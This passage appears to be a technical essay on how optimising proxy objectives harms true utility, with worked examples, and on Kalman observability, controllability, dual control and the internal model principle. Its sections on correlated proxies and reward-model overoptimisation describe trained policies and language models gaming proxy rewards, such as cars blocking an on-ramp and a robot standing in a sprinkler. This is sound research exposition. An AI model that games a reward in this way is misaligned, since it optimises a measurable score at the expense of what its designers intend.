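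Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6. The constraint still has some slack, because 8 + 8 = 16 is below the limit. An optimiser that uses this slack first can raise x to 3.58 without changing y. After that, it must move along the boundary, where each small increase in x lowers y by 2^(x−y) times as much.

| x | y | True utility | y lost per unit of x gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
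| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 |

The first part of the path is close to ideal. Most of the damage comes at the end, where gaining the last quarter unit of x lowers y by two units.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the total is 4, and maximising the proxy raises it only to 4.25. The total can reach 6 along the way, since x can rise to 4 with y still at 2, but it falls when the optimiser gives up the rest of y.

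The optimiser responds to y in this example, even though its objective omits y. If y had started at 1 instead of 3, the optimiser would have taken away one unit instead of three, so y is not a blind spot by the definition used so far. An optimiser that trades a variable away responds to how much of it is left, and its objective gives no reason to leave any.

### The compactness theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when a proxy must do serious harm. They call optimisation u-costly if, on every path along which the proxy converges to its highest value, true utility ends up at or below the number u. (If the proxy only keeps coming back towards its highest value, true utility need only keep coming back to about u or lower.) Their theorem is an equivalence:

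The following two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. The second is that, for every number u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

Here, compact means closed and bounded, so anyone who keeps moving the world in one direction must eventually either run out of resources or bring true utility below u. The two-feature example meets the condition. The constraint keeps each feature below log₂ 20, or about 4.32, so if x + y is at least u, neither feature can be lower than u − 4.32.

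The proof of the harmful direction starts with the set of all feasible states whose true utility is at least u. Because this set is compact, the proxy reaches a maximum somewhere in it. If the lower bound on attribute k is low enough, k can be reduced from that state and the freed resources used to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy is then higher than in any state in the set, so a path on which the proxy converges to its highest value must eventually leave the set permanently.

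B is quantified last, so it can depend on u, the proxy and the attribute. The proof holds the other lower bounds fixed. In the two-feature example, true utility ends at or below 4 if the lower bound on y is below about −0.26, and at or below 0 if the bound is below about −4.32. With a bound of 0, neither result follows. Both the paper and its supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), state the theorem for every omitted attribute. Neth restates it for "some" omitted feature, which is a weaker guarantee of harm.

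A second example from Neth shows how the condition can fail. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. We can lower x and raise y indefinitely while keeping true utility at 4, so the set is unbounded. If x and y must both be at least 0, maximising the proxy drives x to its lower bound and leads to (0, 5), where true utility is 10, the highest of any feasible state.

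The two examples differ in how quickly returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as ∂U/∂s_i divided by ∂C/∂s_i, roughly the true utility gained from spending one more unit of the resource on that attribute. They prove that compactness holds if U and C are sums of separate terms, every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, and every ∂C/∂s_i stays above some positive constant. In the first example, a unit of the resource spent on y at the proxy optimum would add 19 times as much true utility as a unit spent on x. In the second, both sensitivities are constant, and y's is twice x's.

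The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If the proxy is the sum of the first two, maximizing it sets those two at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, for a true utility of 14.1. Setting all four at 5 gives 20.

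Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that this example meets the conditions of their theorem, but a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when the attribute is positive. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources again, so the optimiser stops at zero. The total ends at 14.1 even if the lower bounds are far below zero. If the total starts higher, as it might for a site with a diverse feed and a healthy community, it falls, but the loss is limited.

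### Neth's objections and his two conditions

Neth has two objections to compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail. One is that the harm depends on how low the bounds are. The two-feature example satisfies compactness, but someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because y cannot go below 0. The theorem shows only that the outcome would be bad if the bounds were low enough.

He also objects that the condition excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If no state is worth less than some number, then for any u below that number every state qualifies, and the constraint alone does not stop features from falling without limit. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1, leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The even split is still best and a start at (3, 3) still ends in a loss, but compactness fails.

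This second objection does not refute the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted to guarantee arbitrarily low utility, which is impossible with a bounded utility function. But most worries about proxies are more modest. People want to know whether optimisation will leave them worse off than they could have been, or worse off than they are now. Neth proposes a condition for each.

**Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximises true utility, some omitted feature is above its lower bound.

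Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its bound, so the proxy optimum cannot be the true optimum when this condition holds. It holds in the first example, where the best state has y at 3.32, and fails in the second, where the best state has x at 0. Neth supports the condition by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed resource, where a good settlement would give something to at least some of the parties that the proxy does not represent.

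**Actual Balance** means that some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state.

Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. The condition holds for a start at (3, 3), because the best state with y at 0 is worth only 4.25, less than the start's 6. It fails for a start at (2, 2).

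Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications as a proxy for research success. The department may be better off publishing more papers, even if they are somewhat less significant. Here, Actual Balance is the assumption that papers of minimal significance would leave the department worse off than it is now, however many it published.

With this assumption, the argument is short, because the basic theorem already guarantees that the feature will reach its bound. Almost all of the dispute is then about whether the assumption is true of a given feature. This is still an advance, because people can often judge that. They only need to rank states as better or worse, whereas compactness depends on the numerical scale of utility.

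Neth also measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the proxy optimum. In the first example this loss is 2.40, and finding and maximising the true utility function is worth doing if the effort reduces utility by less than that. Actual proxy loss uses the starting state instead of the best feasible state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

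These results all concern the long run, and none gives a rate. The model allows an optimiser that takes a million years to reach the corner, as well as one that makes things better for most of that time. A weak optimiser that started at (3, 3) and stopped once it had used up the slack would end within 0.06 of the best possible total.

### Including every variable with the wrong weights

A designer could respond by putting every variable into the proxy, even if the weights are guesses. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such proxies, which increase in every attribute the designer cares about but may trade attributes off at different rates than the designer would. The paper assumes that the set of feasible attribute combinations is bounded, and its frontier consists of the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling.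 It proves that such a proxy can lead to true utility of η or less, whatever optimiser pursues it, if and only if some state on the frontier has true utility of η or less.

The frontier in Neth's first example runs from (4.25, 0) to (0, 4.25), and its two ends are the worst states on it. If the proxy is x + w·y, the optimum has 2^x = 20/(1 + w) and 2^y = 20w/(1 + w), as long as y is not negative. With w = 1/2, x + y is 6.47, close to the best value of 6.64. With w = 1/10, it is 5.05. When w is 1/19 or less, y is 0, the same result as if the proxy had omitted y.

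Over an infinite horizon, any positive weight on temperature was enough for the reactor, because its temperature error could grow without limit. In Neth's example, y can lose only a few units before it reaches its bound, so a token weight achieved nothing, though a roughly correct weight was enough.

Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies exist, and they state that this does not make such proxies likely. Their theorem also allows for good outcomes, since a proxy that increases in every attribute leads to the frontier without wasting resources, and on some frontiers every state is acceptable.

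### Proxies that are only correlated with the goal

Many proxies include features the designer doesn't care about in themselves. For example, a school might track attendance because pupils who attend tend to learn more. Neth points out that the basic theorem covers such cases, since it requires only that the proxy increase in its own features. If the designer cares only about y and the proxy is x, maximising x still drives y to its bound.

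The two features can be perfectly correlated before optimisation. Suppose all the recorded states in the two-feature example are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Here x predicts y exactly, because the constraint was never binding and both features rose and fell together. Once an optimiser reaches the boundary, it can increase one feature only by reducing the other.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour such as typical human driving. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

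In one test case, a few autonomous cars influence traffic on a simulated highway. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two rise together in normal driving. But the policy optimised for average speed has the autonomous cars block the on-ramp, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. The two groups compete for the same stretch of road, and average speed does not measure how long any one car has waited.

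Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same comparison in four other settings. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omitted the political damage from lockdown decisions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin over the patient's health. For a language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In a grid world, a robot watering tomatoes also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that made all the plants look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

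| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it did worse than leaving the base policy alone. The table can't be used to estimate how often a correlated proxy fails, because the settings are not a random sample. Earlier work had already used the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators as examples of reward hacking.

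A simple decomposition explains how the correlation breaks down. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. An optimiser can raise the proxy through either part. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy. χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's, giving heavy weight to those that were rare under the base policy. If r is 0.9 and χ² is 4, the remainder can account for at most 0.87 of the proxy gain, so a proxy gain of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.70. If χ² is 100, the remainder can account for up to 4.36, so even a proxy gain of 4 does not guarantee any true gain.

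The inequality applies only if the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes did. That is why a perfect correlation on the diagonal gave no protection at (4.25, 0), a state outside the records. In a related result for continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can agree with the true utility to any chosen accuracy on all but a tiny share of sampled states and still have its maximum at the worst state. They construct such a proxy by adding a very thin spike at that state, and concede that it is not a natural one.

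### The shape of the over-optimisation curve

As optimisation proceeds from (3, 3), true utility rises from 6 to 6.58 and then falls to 4.25. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make proxies increasingly far from it. As they optimised each proxy harder, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. People do not design rewards at random, so the figure does not carry over to real systems, but it shows that optimising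 an imperfect proxy often causes no decline in true reward.

They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and any reward function increases in a fixed direction across it. An optimiser moves in the direction that increases the proxy reward until it reaches a face, then moves along that face. This still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

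In two dimensions, if the proxy's direction differs from the true reward's by θ degrees, a fraction θ/180 of the directions that raise the proxy lower the true reward. At 30 degrees, this is one in six. Whether the true reward falls depends on whether the optimiser meets a face that runs in one of those directions. The conflict again comes from a shared resource, because a time step spent in one state is not available for another.

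The best-known curves come from research on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its judgements and optimised against the proxies. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence K, which measures how far the trained model's responses have moved from the original model's. Gold reward at first rose in proportion to √K and then declined. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the decline was smaller with larger reward models and more training data.

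A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports similar deterioration in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and in methods that only select among finished responses. Optimising harder does not always have this effect, though the survey presents it as a systematic result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which selection by an imperfect proxy could lead to steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. For example, a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all responses correctly, so it does no harm.

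Neth's examples produce three of these four shapes. On the path from (3, 3), true utility rises and then falls. If the world starts at the even split, true utility declines at once, because there is no slack and any gain in x forces a loss that outweighs it. If the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y, an optimiser that reduces x only as much as necessary raises true utility all the way.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the controller learns about these rewards from M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the gain over the original policy is at most

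σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. The ceiling itself rises very slowly with more data. If p is 1, it is 4.2σ for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000.

The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. In both the theoretical model and the experiment, every comparison reflects the full true reward, with or without noise, so more data can correct a proxy's errors about any variable that affects that reward. If a variable did not affect the comparisons, collecting more of them would not make the proxy account for it.

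## Variables the sensors miss or the actuators cannot reach

A controller may fail to respond to a variable even when its objective is correct. Suppose the reactor's designer now gives temperature errors a large weight in the objective. The controller may still do nothing about them, either because none of its readings depends on the temperature or because its valve cannot change the temperature. Control theory has an exact test for each case.

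### Observability and controllability

Rudolf Kalman introduced the concepts of controllability and observability in the 1950s. Friedland's *Controllability and Observability* describes the puzzle that led to them. Engineers had tried to stabilise plants with controllers designed to cancel the growing mode exactly, but this method fails even when the cancellation is perfect. Kalman showed that the mode continues to grow, but either the input no longer affects it or it no longer appears in the output.

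Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, calls a plant completely controllable if some input can bring it from any starting state to zero in a finite time. He calls it completely observable if readings over a finite time determine every state variable exactly. For a linear plant with n state variables, both tests count independent rows or columns, which is what the rank of a matrix measures:

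controllable: the columns B, AB, ..., A^(n−1)B have rank n

observable: the rows C, CA, ..., CA^(n−1) have rank n

The observability test comes from differentiating the reading, Cx. Its rate of change is CAx plus a term that depends only on the input, which the controller knows. The second derivative contains CA²x, and so on. Each independent row of C, CA, CA² and so on gives one more equation for the unknown state. In the controllability test, B is the direction in which the input pushes the state, and AB is the direction in which the plant then carries that push.

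For the reactor, B is (1, 1) and AB is (0, 1). These vectors are linearly independent, so a single valve can bring both deviations to zero. This works only because temperature errors grow and output errors do not. If both grew at the same rate, the valve would push them equally and could not change the difference between them. Kalman gives a similar example in which one input drives two identical subsystems.

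Whether the reactor is observable depends on what its single sensor measures:

| Sensor reading | C | CA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rate | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Temperature | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Sum of the two deviations | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 |

A sensor for the sum is enough, but a perfect thermometer is not, because temperature readings cannot reveal an error in the output rate. That error stays constant and has no effect on the temperature. Friedland gives the example of a mass whose controller measures only velocity. However well it regulates velocity, any error in the starting position remains indefinitely.

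A plant can also lose controllability when a digital controller samples it at certain intervals, as Kalman proves, and it can lose observability in the same way. For example, a temperature that swings around its target once every two hours crosses the target every hour, so hourly readings that coincide with the crossings always show zero error.

### The reactor without a thermometer

Suppose a controller measures only the output rate, x1, and its cost is the integral of x1² + q·x2² + u², with q as large as we like. Two runs start with the same output rate but with temperature errors of 0 and 0.01 degrees. The controller may have unlimited memory and computing power. If it uses random numbers, it gets the same ones in both runs.

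The first readings are identical, so the first actions are too. Since dx1/dt = u does not involve x2, identical actions lead to identical readings, and the two runs never diverge in anything the controller can measure. The temperatures do diverge. Subtracting one temperature equation from the other cancels u, so the gap between them grows at a rate equal to itself:

gap = 0.01·e^t

The gap between the two runs is about 0.03 degrees after one hour, 1.5 after five and 220 after ten. The controller might do well in one run by luck, but in at least one of them the error is at least half the gap, or 110 degrees after ten hours. Over an infinite horizon, every controller therefore has an infinite cost in at least one run. Raising q does not help, because it changes the penalty on the error but not the sensor readings.

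The same limit applies when a controller's readings are ratings from people who see only part of an outcome. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) cites an analysis by Bennett that connects groups of indistinguishable states to unavoidable regret, the loss compared with making the best decision for each state.

Without the thermometer, the controller can still estimate the temperature for a while. Given the starting temperature to within 0.01 degrees and an exact model, it can calculate how much heat its own valve has added. The estimate stays within 1 degree of the actual temperature for about 4.6 hours. This does not count as responding to the temperature, because the estimate would not change if an outside influence changed the temperature.

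### A valve that does not affect the temperature

Now put the thermometer back, and suppose the valve acts only on the output rate:

dx1/dt = u

dx2/dt = x2

B is (1, 0) and AB is (0, 0), so the matrix [B AB] has rank 1. The temperature error follows x2(0)·e^t whatever the controller does. Over any finite horizon, the temperature term therefore adds the same amount to the cost for every input. The optimal rule has k2 = 0, so the controller does not respond to the temperature, even though it measures it and the cost includes it.

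A controller can respond to a variable it cannot change if that variable affects one it can. For example, a thermostat responds to the outdoor temperature because it affects the indoor temperature.

It is dangerous to treat such a variable as controllable by mistake. Suppose a measurement error gives B as (1, 0.001). The plant now passes the rank test, and a standard design that aims for two decay rates of 1 gives

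u = x1 − 4000·x2

On the real plant, a starting temperature error of 0.01 degrees grows to only 0.027 after an hour. By then, the controller has pushed the output rate 109 units off target trying to correct it. Friedland warns that a design based on such a modeling error can perform well in simulation, where the model contains the same error, but fail in practice.

Friedland also distinguishes two physical reasons why an input may be unable to affect a variable. When two carts push against each other, the force between them cannot move their common centre of mass, whatever their masses are; only an external force can. In an electrical bridge, there is a voltage that the input cannot affect, but only while the component values satisfy the exact relation that balances the bridge. Changing a single component restores control.

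### Four kinds of state

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proves that a suitable change of variables divides the state of any linear plant into four parts, some of which may be empty. This is the Kalman decomposition. Different versions of the reactor put its temperature in each part:

- Reachable and observable: a thermometer measures the temperature and the valve affects it.
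- Reachable but unobservable: the valve affects it, but there is no thermometer.
- Observable but unreachable: there is a thermometer, but the valve has no effect.
- Neither: there is no thermometer and the valve has no effect.

The plant's input-output behaviour is how its readings respond to inputs when it starts at rest. Only the part that is both reachable (meaning controllable here) and observable affects this behaviour. Inputs cannot move the unreachable parts, so those parts stay at zero when the plant starts at rest. The unobservable parts may move, but their motion never affects a reading.

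If engineers pulsed the valve of the reactor without a thermometer and recorded the output rate, dx1/dt = u would fit their data perfectly, and they would have no reason to suspect a second variable. Gilbert's *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (1963) attributes many inaccurate stability analyses to this limitation of input-output models.

Hidden parts are not always visible in the original equations either. In one of Friedland's examples, the input appears in all four state equations and all four variables contribute to the reading. After a change of variables, the plant turns out to be

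dz1/dt = −z1 + u

dz2/dt = −2·z2

dz3/dt = −3·z3 + u

dz4/dt = −4·z4

y = z1 + z2

Only z1 is both reachable and observable, so in tests the plant behaves like one with a single variable. The other three variables decay on their own, so they do no harm. Kalman gives a more dangerous example with three variables, in which a mode that grows like e^(2t) cancels out of the relation between input and output.

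He also describes an analog computer simulation with an unstable hidden part. Electrical noise disturbs this part and the instability magnifies the disturbance, but the output remains correct as long as the circuits behave linearly. Then the hidden part exceeds the circuits' range and the computer stops working. The output may therefore show no sign of the problem until the linear model has already failed.

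### Estimating a variable without its own sensor

The controller can respond to temperature without a thermometer if another reading depends on temperature, such as a pressure that rises with it. A reading that is only correlated with temperature is not enough. Suppose that disturbances in the feed usually change output and temperature by the same amount. A controller that measures only the output rate could then estimate the starting temperature quite well, but it would not respond to temperature, because changing the temperature alone would not change any reading.

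Memory can reveal a variable that no single reading shows. Suppose heat slightly speeds up production, so that

dx1/dt = u + 0.1·x2

With a sensor for x1 alone, CA is now (0, 0.1), and the rank is 2. If the valve is at its normal position and the output rate rises by 0.03 in six minutes, the temperature is about 3 degrees too high. The controller needs at least two readings to detect this, and it must record its own actions to subtract their effect.

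An observer, of which the Kalman filter is one example, does this continuously. With x̂ for the estimate and L for the correction gains, its equation is

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

Subtracting this from the plant's equation shows how the estimation error e = x − x̂ evolves:

de/dt = (A − LC)e

Johansson states that, in general, a designer can choose the error's growth and decay rates freely if and only if the plant is observable. In the reactor with the extra coupling, setting L to (3, 40) makes both decay rates 1. If the coupling were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the second entry of L would have to be 4,000. A misreading of only 0.01 in the output rate would then change the temperature estimate by 40 degrees per hour. The reactor passes the rank test with either coupling, so passing does not guarantee a usable estimate.

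The input u does not appear in the equation for the observer's estimation error, so a designer can choose the observer and control gains separately, as in LQG control. If each design is stable, so is the whole loop. This result, the separation principle, relies on an exact model, as Doyle's counterexample showed, and does not generally hold for nonlinear plants.

### Belief states

An estimate is a single guess, and sometimes the best action depends on how uncertain that guess is. In a partially observed decision problem, the controller must choose actions without seeing the full state. The controller's belief state is the probability it assigns to each possible state, given its past readings and actions. The belief contains everything in that history that the controller needs to choose well. In the LQG problem, the belief is a normal distribution, so an estimate and its error covariance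 describe it completely.

For example, the reactor's cooling jacket might at first be equally likely to be clear or blocked. Each hour a gauge reads "high" with probability 0.8 if the jacket is blocked and 0.2 if it is clear. By Bayes' rule, one high reading raises the probability of a blockage from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. A low reading then brings it back to 0.8. A controller that has seen high, high, low should therefore act the same as one that has seen a single high reading.

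Suppose that cleaning the jacket costs 10 and running the reactor with a blocked jacket costs 20. The controller can also open the feed valve briefly, at a cost of 1, which reveals for certain whether the jacket is blocked. It then cleans the jacket only if necessary. The expected costs are:

| Probability of a blockage | Run | Clean | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.2 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
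| 0.8 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.94 | 18.8 | 10 | 10.4 |

Testing is best in the two middle rows, where the controller is less certain. A controller that treats the more likely state as a fact would never test. At a probability of 0.2, it would assume that the jacket is clear and that running costs nothing, so a test that costs 1 would seem wasteful.

### Actions that produce information

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum used the term dual control for problems like this, in which an action affects both the plant and what the controller will later know. He called information-gathering actions probing. Certainty equivalence means acting on an estimate as if it were the true state. It is optimal in the LQG problem because no action can change the accuracy of the estimate, so probing would only worsen performance.

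Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, distinguish passive from active adaptation. A passively adaptive controller learns from whatever readings its actions produce, while an actively adaptive one accounts for how its present action will affect what it learns. For linear plants with quadratic costs, they concluded that certainty equivalence holds if and only if actions don't affect the error covariance of the estimate. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, gave a counterexample to the "only if" part. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), their counterexample shows that certainty equivalence can be optimal in some systems where actions do affect the covariance.

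A controller can take uncertainty into account and still never probe the system to reduce it. Suppose setting a valve to u changes an error by +u or −u per step, depending on the wiring, and both are equally likely. The error starts at 10, and the penalty at each step is the square of the error that remains. The expected penalty for the next step is 100 + u², so a controller that looks only one step ahead sets u = 0. It gets no information about the wiring, and the penalty stays at 100 per step, or 1,000 over ten steps. Setting u = 1 raises the expected penalty for the first step to 101, but the result reveals the wiring, so the controller can remove the whole error at the next step and keep the expected total at 101. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the same problem, in which caution under high uncertainty entirely prevents learning.

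Certainty equivalence can also deprive a controller of information. Suppose a sensor's reading contains the product of the input and the state. If the estimated error is zero, the controller sets the input to zero, and the reading then contains no information about the state. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) studies linear plants with sensors of this general kind, where a parameter sets the strength of the information. At intermediate strengths, the advantage of a policy that probes occasionally over a controller with no feedback grows at least in proportion to the running time, while the advantage of certainty equivalence stays bounded. At high strengths, the advantage of certainty equivalence also grows with time.

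Optimal dual control is usually too hard to compute because the controller has to plan over future beliefs as well as future states, so practical methods approximate it. Probing helps only if an informative action is available. In the original reactor without a thermometer, no valve movement makes the output rate depend on the temperature, so probing would not help.

### Requisite variety

Kalman wanted a general theory of how much information each type of control requires. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already found a simple lower limit, the law of requisite variety, which is based on counting possibilities rather than on a model of the plant.

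Suppose a disturbance raises a temperature by 1 to 6 degrees. The controller sees which disturbance has occurred and can apply no cooling, 2 degrees of cooling or 4 degrees. The table shows the resulting temperature error:

| Disturbance | No cooling | Cool by 2 | Cool by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | **2** | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | **1** | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | **2** | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | **1** |
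| 6 | 6 | 4 | **2** |

The bold entries show a rule that reduces the six disturbances to two outcomes. No rule can reduce them to one, because the controller has only three actions and must use the same one for at least two disturbances. Those two disturbances lead to different outcomes, since no column contains the same outcome twice. In any such table with D disturbances and A actions, every rule leaves at least D/A outcomes.

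The sensors impose a similar limit. If the controller can tell only whether the disturbance is above or below 3.5, a fixed rule can use at most two of the three actions. Under the law, at least three outcomes must then remain, and the best rule for this table leaves four.

The law assumes that the outcomes within each column all differ. If shutting down the reactor brings it to the same temperature whatever the disturbance, that one action is enough for all six disturbances. Having many actions also does not guarantee control. If the valve does not affect the temperature, all the columns of the temperature table are identical, and adding valve settings makes no difference.

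### One test, different repairs

Kalman found that the tests for controllability and observability turn into each other if we replace A with its transpose A', exchange the roles of inputs and readings, and reverse time. The relationship extends to optimal designs. *Duality Between Estimation and Control* describes estimation from incomplete, noisy readings as equivalent, in a certain sense, to the linear-quadratic regulator problem.

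The condition under which a regulator's cost guarantees stability also has the same form, with the costed deviations H in place of the readings C. In the reactor, omitting temperature from the cost gives H = (1, 0), and omitting the thermometer gives C = (1, 0). Multiplying either by A gives (0, 0), so both fail with rank 1 and miss the same growing mode. A valve that does not affect the temperature fails too, since B' is also (1, 0).

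If the objective has no temperature term, the controller could prevent the runaway, but doing so would not improve the objective. Over an infinite horizon, any positive weight on temperature fixes this. If there is no thermometer, preventing the runaway would improve the objective, but the controller lacks the information to determine which way to act. The designer can fix this by adding a sensor or a physical connection that lets the temperature affect an existing one. If the valve has no effect on temperature, the designer has to add another actuator or change the plant.

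Duality also reveals a case in which a sensor works but the estimator ignores it. In the one-variable plant dx/dt = x + u, let the noise in the reading have intensity 1. If P is the variance of the estimation error and the model includes no disturbances, the Kalman filter's equation is

dP/dt = 2P − P²

The right-hand side is the same expression that gave the regulator two solutions when the cost function left out the state. If the designer assumes the starting state is known exactly, P starts at 0 and stays there. The filter then gives the sensor readings no weight, however far the real state has drifted. Any initial uncertainty, or any disturbance in the model, makes P grow until the filter uses the readings.

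If a reactor's controller has no thermometer and no temperature term in its cost function, it needs both to respond to temperature errors that its own valve did not cause. Adding only the thermometer does not change the optimal rule, u = −x1. Adding only the cost term makes the controller allow for the heat from its valve, which it can calculate, but it still cannot respond to temperature errors from any other source.

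## What the controller must carry in its internal state

A controller with no memory can react to an error, but it often cannot remove one. Consider a plant with a single variable,

dx/dt = −x + u + d

where d is a constant disturbance of 1 that no sensor measures. With feedback in proportion to the error, u = −9x, this becomes dx/dt = −10x + 1, and x settles at 0.1. A gain of 99 would reduce the error to 0.01, but no finite gain reduces it to zero. Cancelling d takes a lasting push of −1, and this controller pushes only while there is an error.

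The usual remedy, integral action, adds a piece of internal state that accumulates the error:

dz/dt = x

u = −9x − 25z

The integrator z stops changing only when the error x is zero, so the loop can settle only at zero error. It does settle, because both decay rates are 5. At that point z is 0.04, and the term −25z supplies all of the control input u, which is −1. If d later rises to 3, z moves to 0.12 and the error returns to zero. The error still goes to zero if the actuator is 10 percent too weak. With the same actuator, a controller that used a fixed offset based on a known d, u = −9x − 1, would leave an error of 0.011.

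If d grows at unit rate, the push from the integrator must grow at that rate too. So z must rise by 1/25 per unit of time, which it does only if x stays at 1/25. This remaining error is one over the integrator's gain. A second integrator, which accumulates z, would remove it.

For an oscillating disturbance such as d = sin t, the controller needs an oscillator. One version has two internal variables, p and q, with dp/dt = q, dq/dt = −p + x and u = −9x − q. When x is zero, p and q keep oscillating at the disturbance's frequency. The table gives the long-run error, or its amplitude if the error oscillates.

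| Disturbance | No memory | Integrator | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Growing at unit rate | grows | 0.04 | grows |
| sin t | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0 |
| sin 2t | 0.098 | 0.069 | 0.099 |

Each controller fully cancels only the kind of disturbance that its internal state can reproduce without any input. The controller with an oscillator does not help against a constant push, and if the disturbance's frequency doubles, it does slightly worse than a controller with no memory.

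### The internal model principle

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a general version that uses only sets and functions. Time moves in steps, and the total system consists of a plant, a controller and an "exosystem", the part of the outside world that generates the disturbance or the signal to track. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Internal stability: from any start, the total system reaches a set of states, the attractor, in which the exosystem's state fixes everything else.
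- Perfect regulation: the error is zero everywhere on the attractor.
- Error feedback: while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Exosystem detectability: on the attractor, the sequence of controller states reveals the state of the exosystem.

Write γ(e) for the controller's state when the exosystem is in state e, α_E for the exosystem's step and α_C for the controller's own step while the error is zero. The theorem is that α_C exists, that γ gives different controller states to different exosystem states, and that

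α_C(γ(e)) = γ(α_E(e))

A "model" here is a faithful copy of the exosystem's motion among the controller's own states. Stepping the exosystem forward and then finding the corresponding controller state gives the same result as starting from the corresponding controller state and stepping the controller forward.

Suppose a neighbouring process heats a room by 0, 1 and 2 degrees in turn and then starts again. A controller that keeps the error at zero gets no information from the error, so it has to count through the cycle itself, which takes at least three internal states. The general proof is similar. If two exosystem states shared a controller state, error feedback would make all the controller's later states equal too. Detectability would then imply that the two exosystem states were the same. For the constant disturbance above, the exosystem is dd/dt = 0, and the integrator has the same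 equation whenever x is zero.

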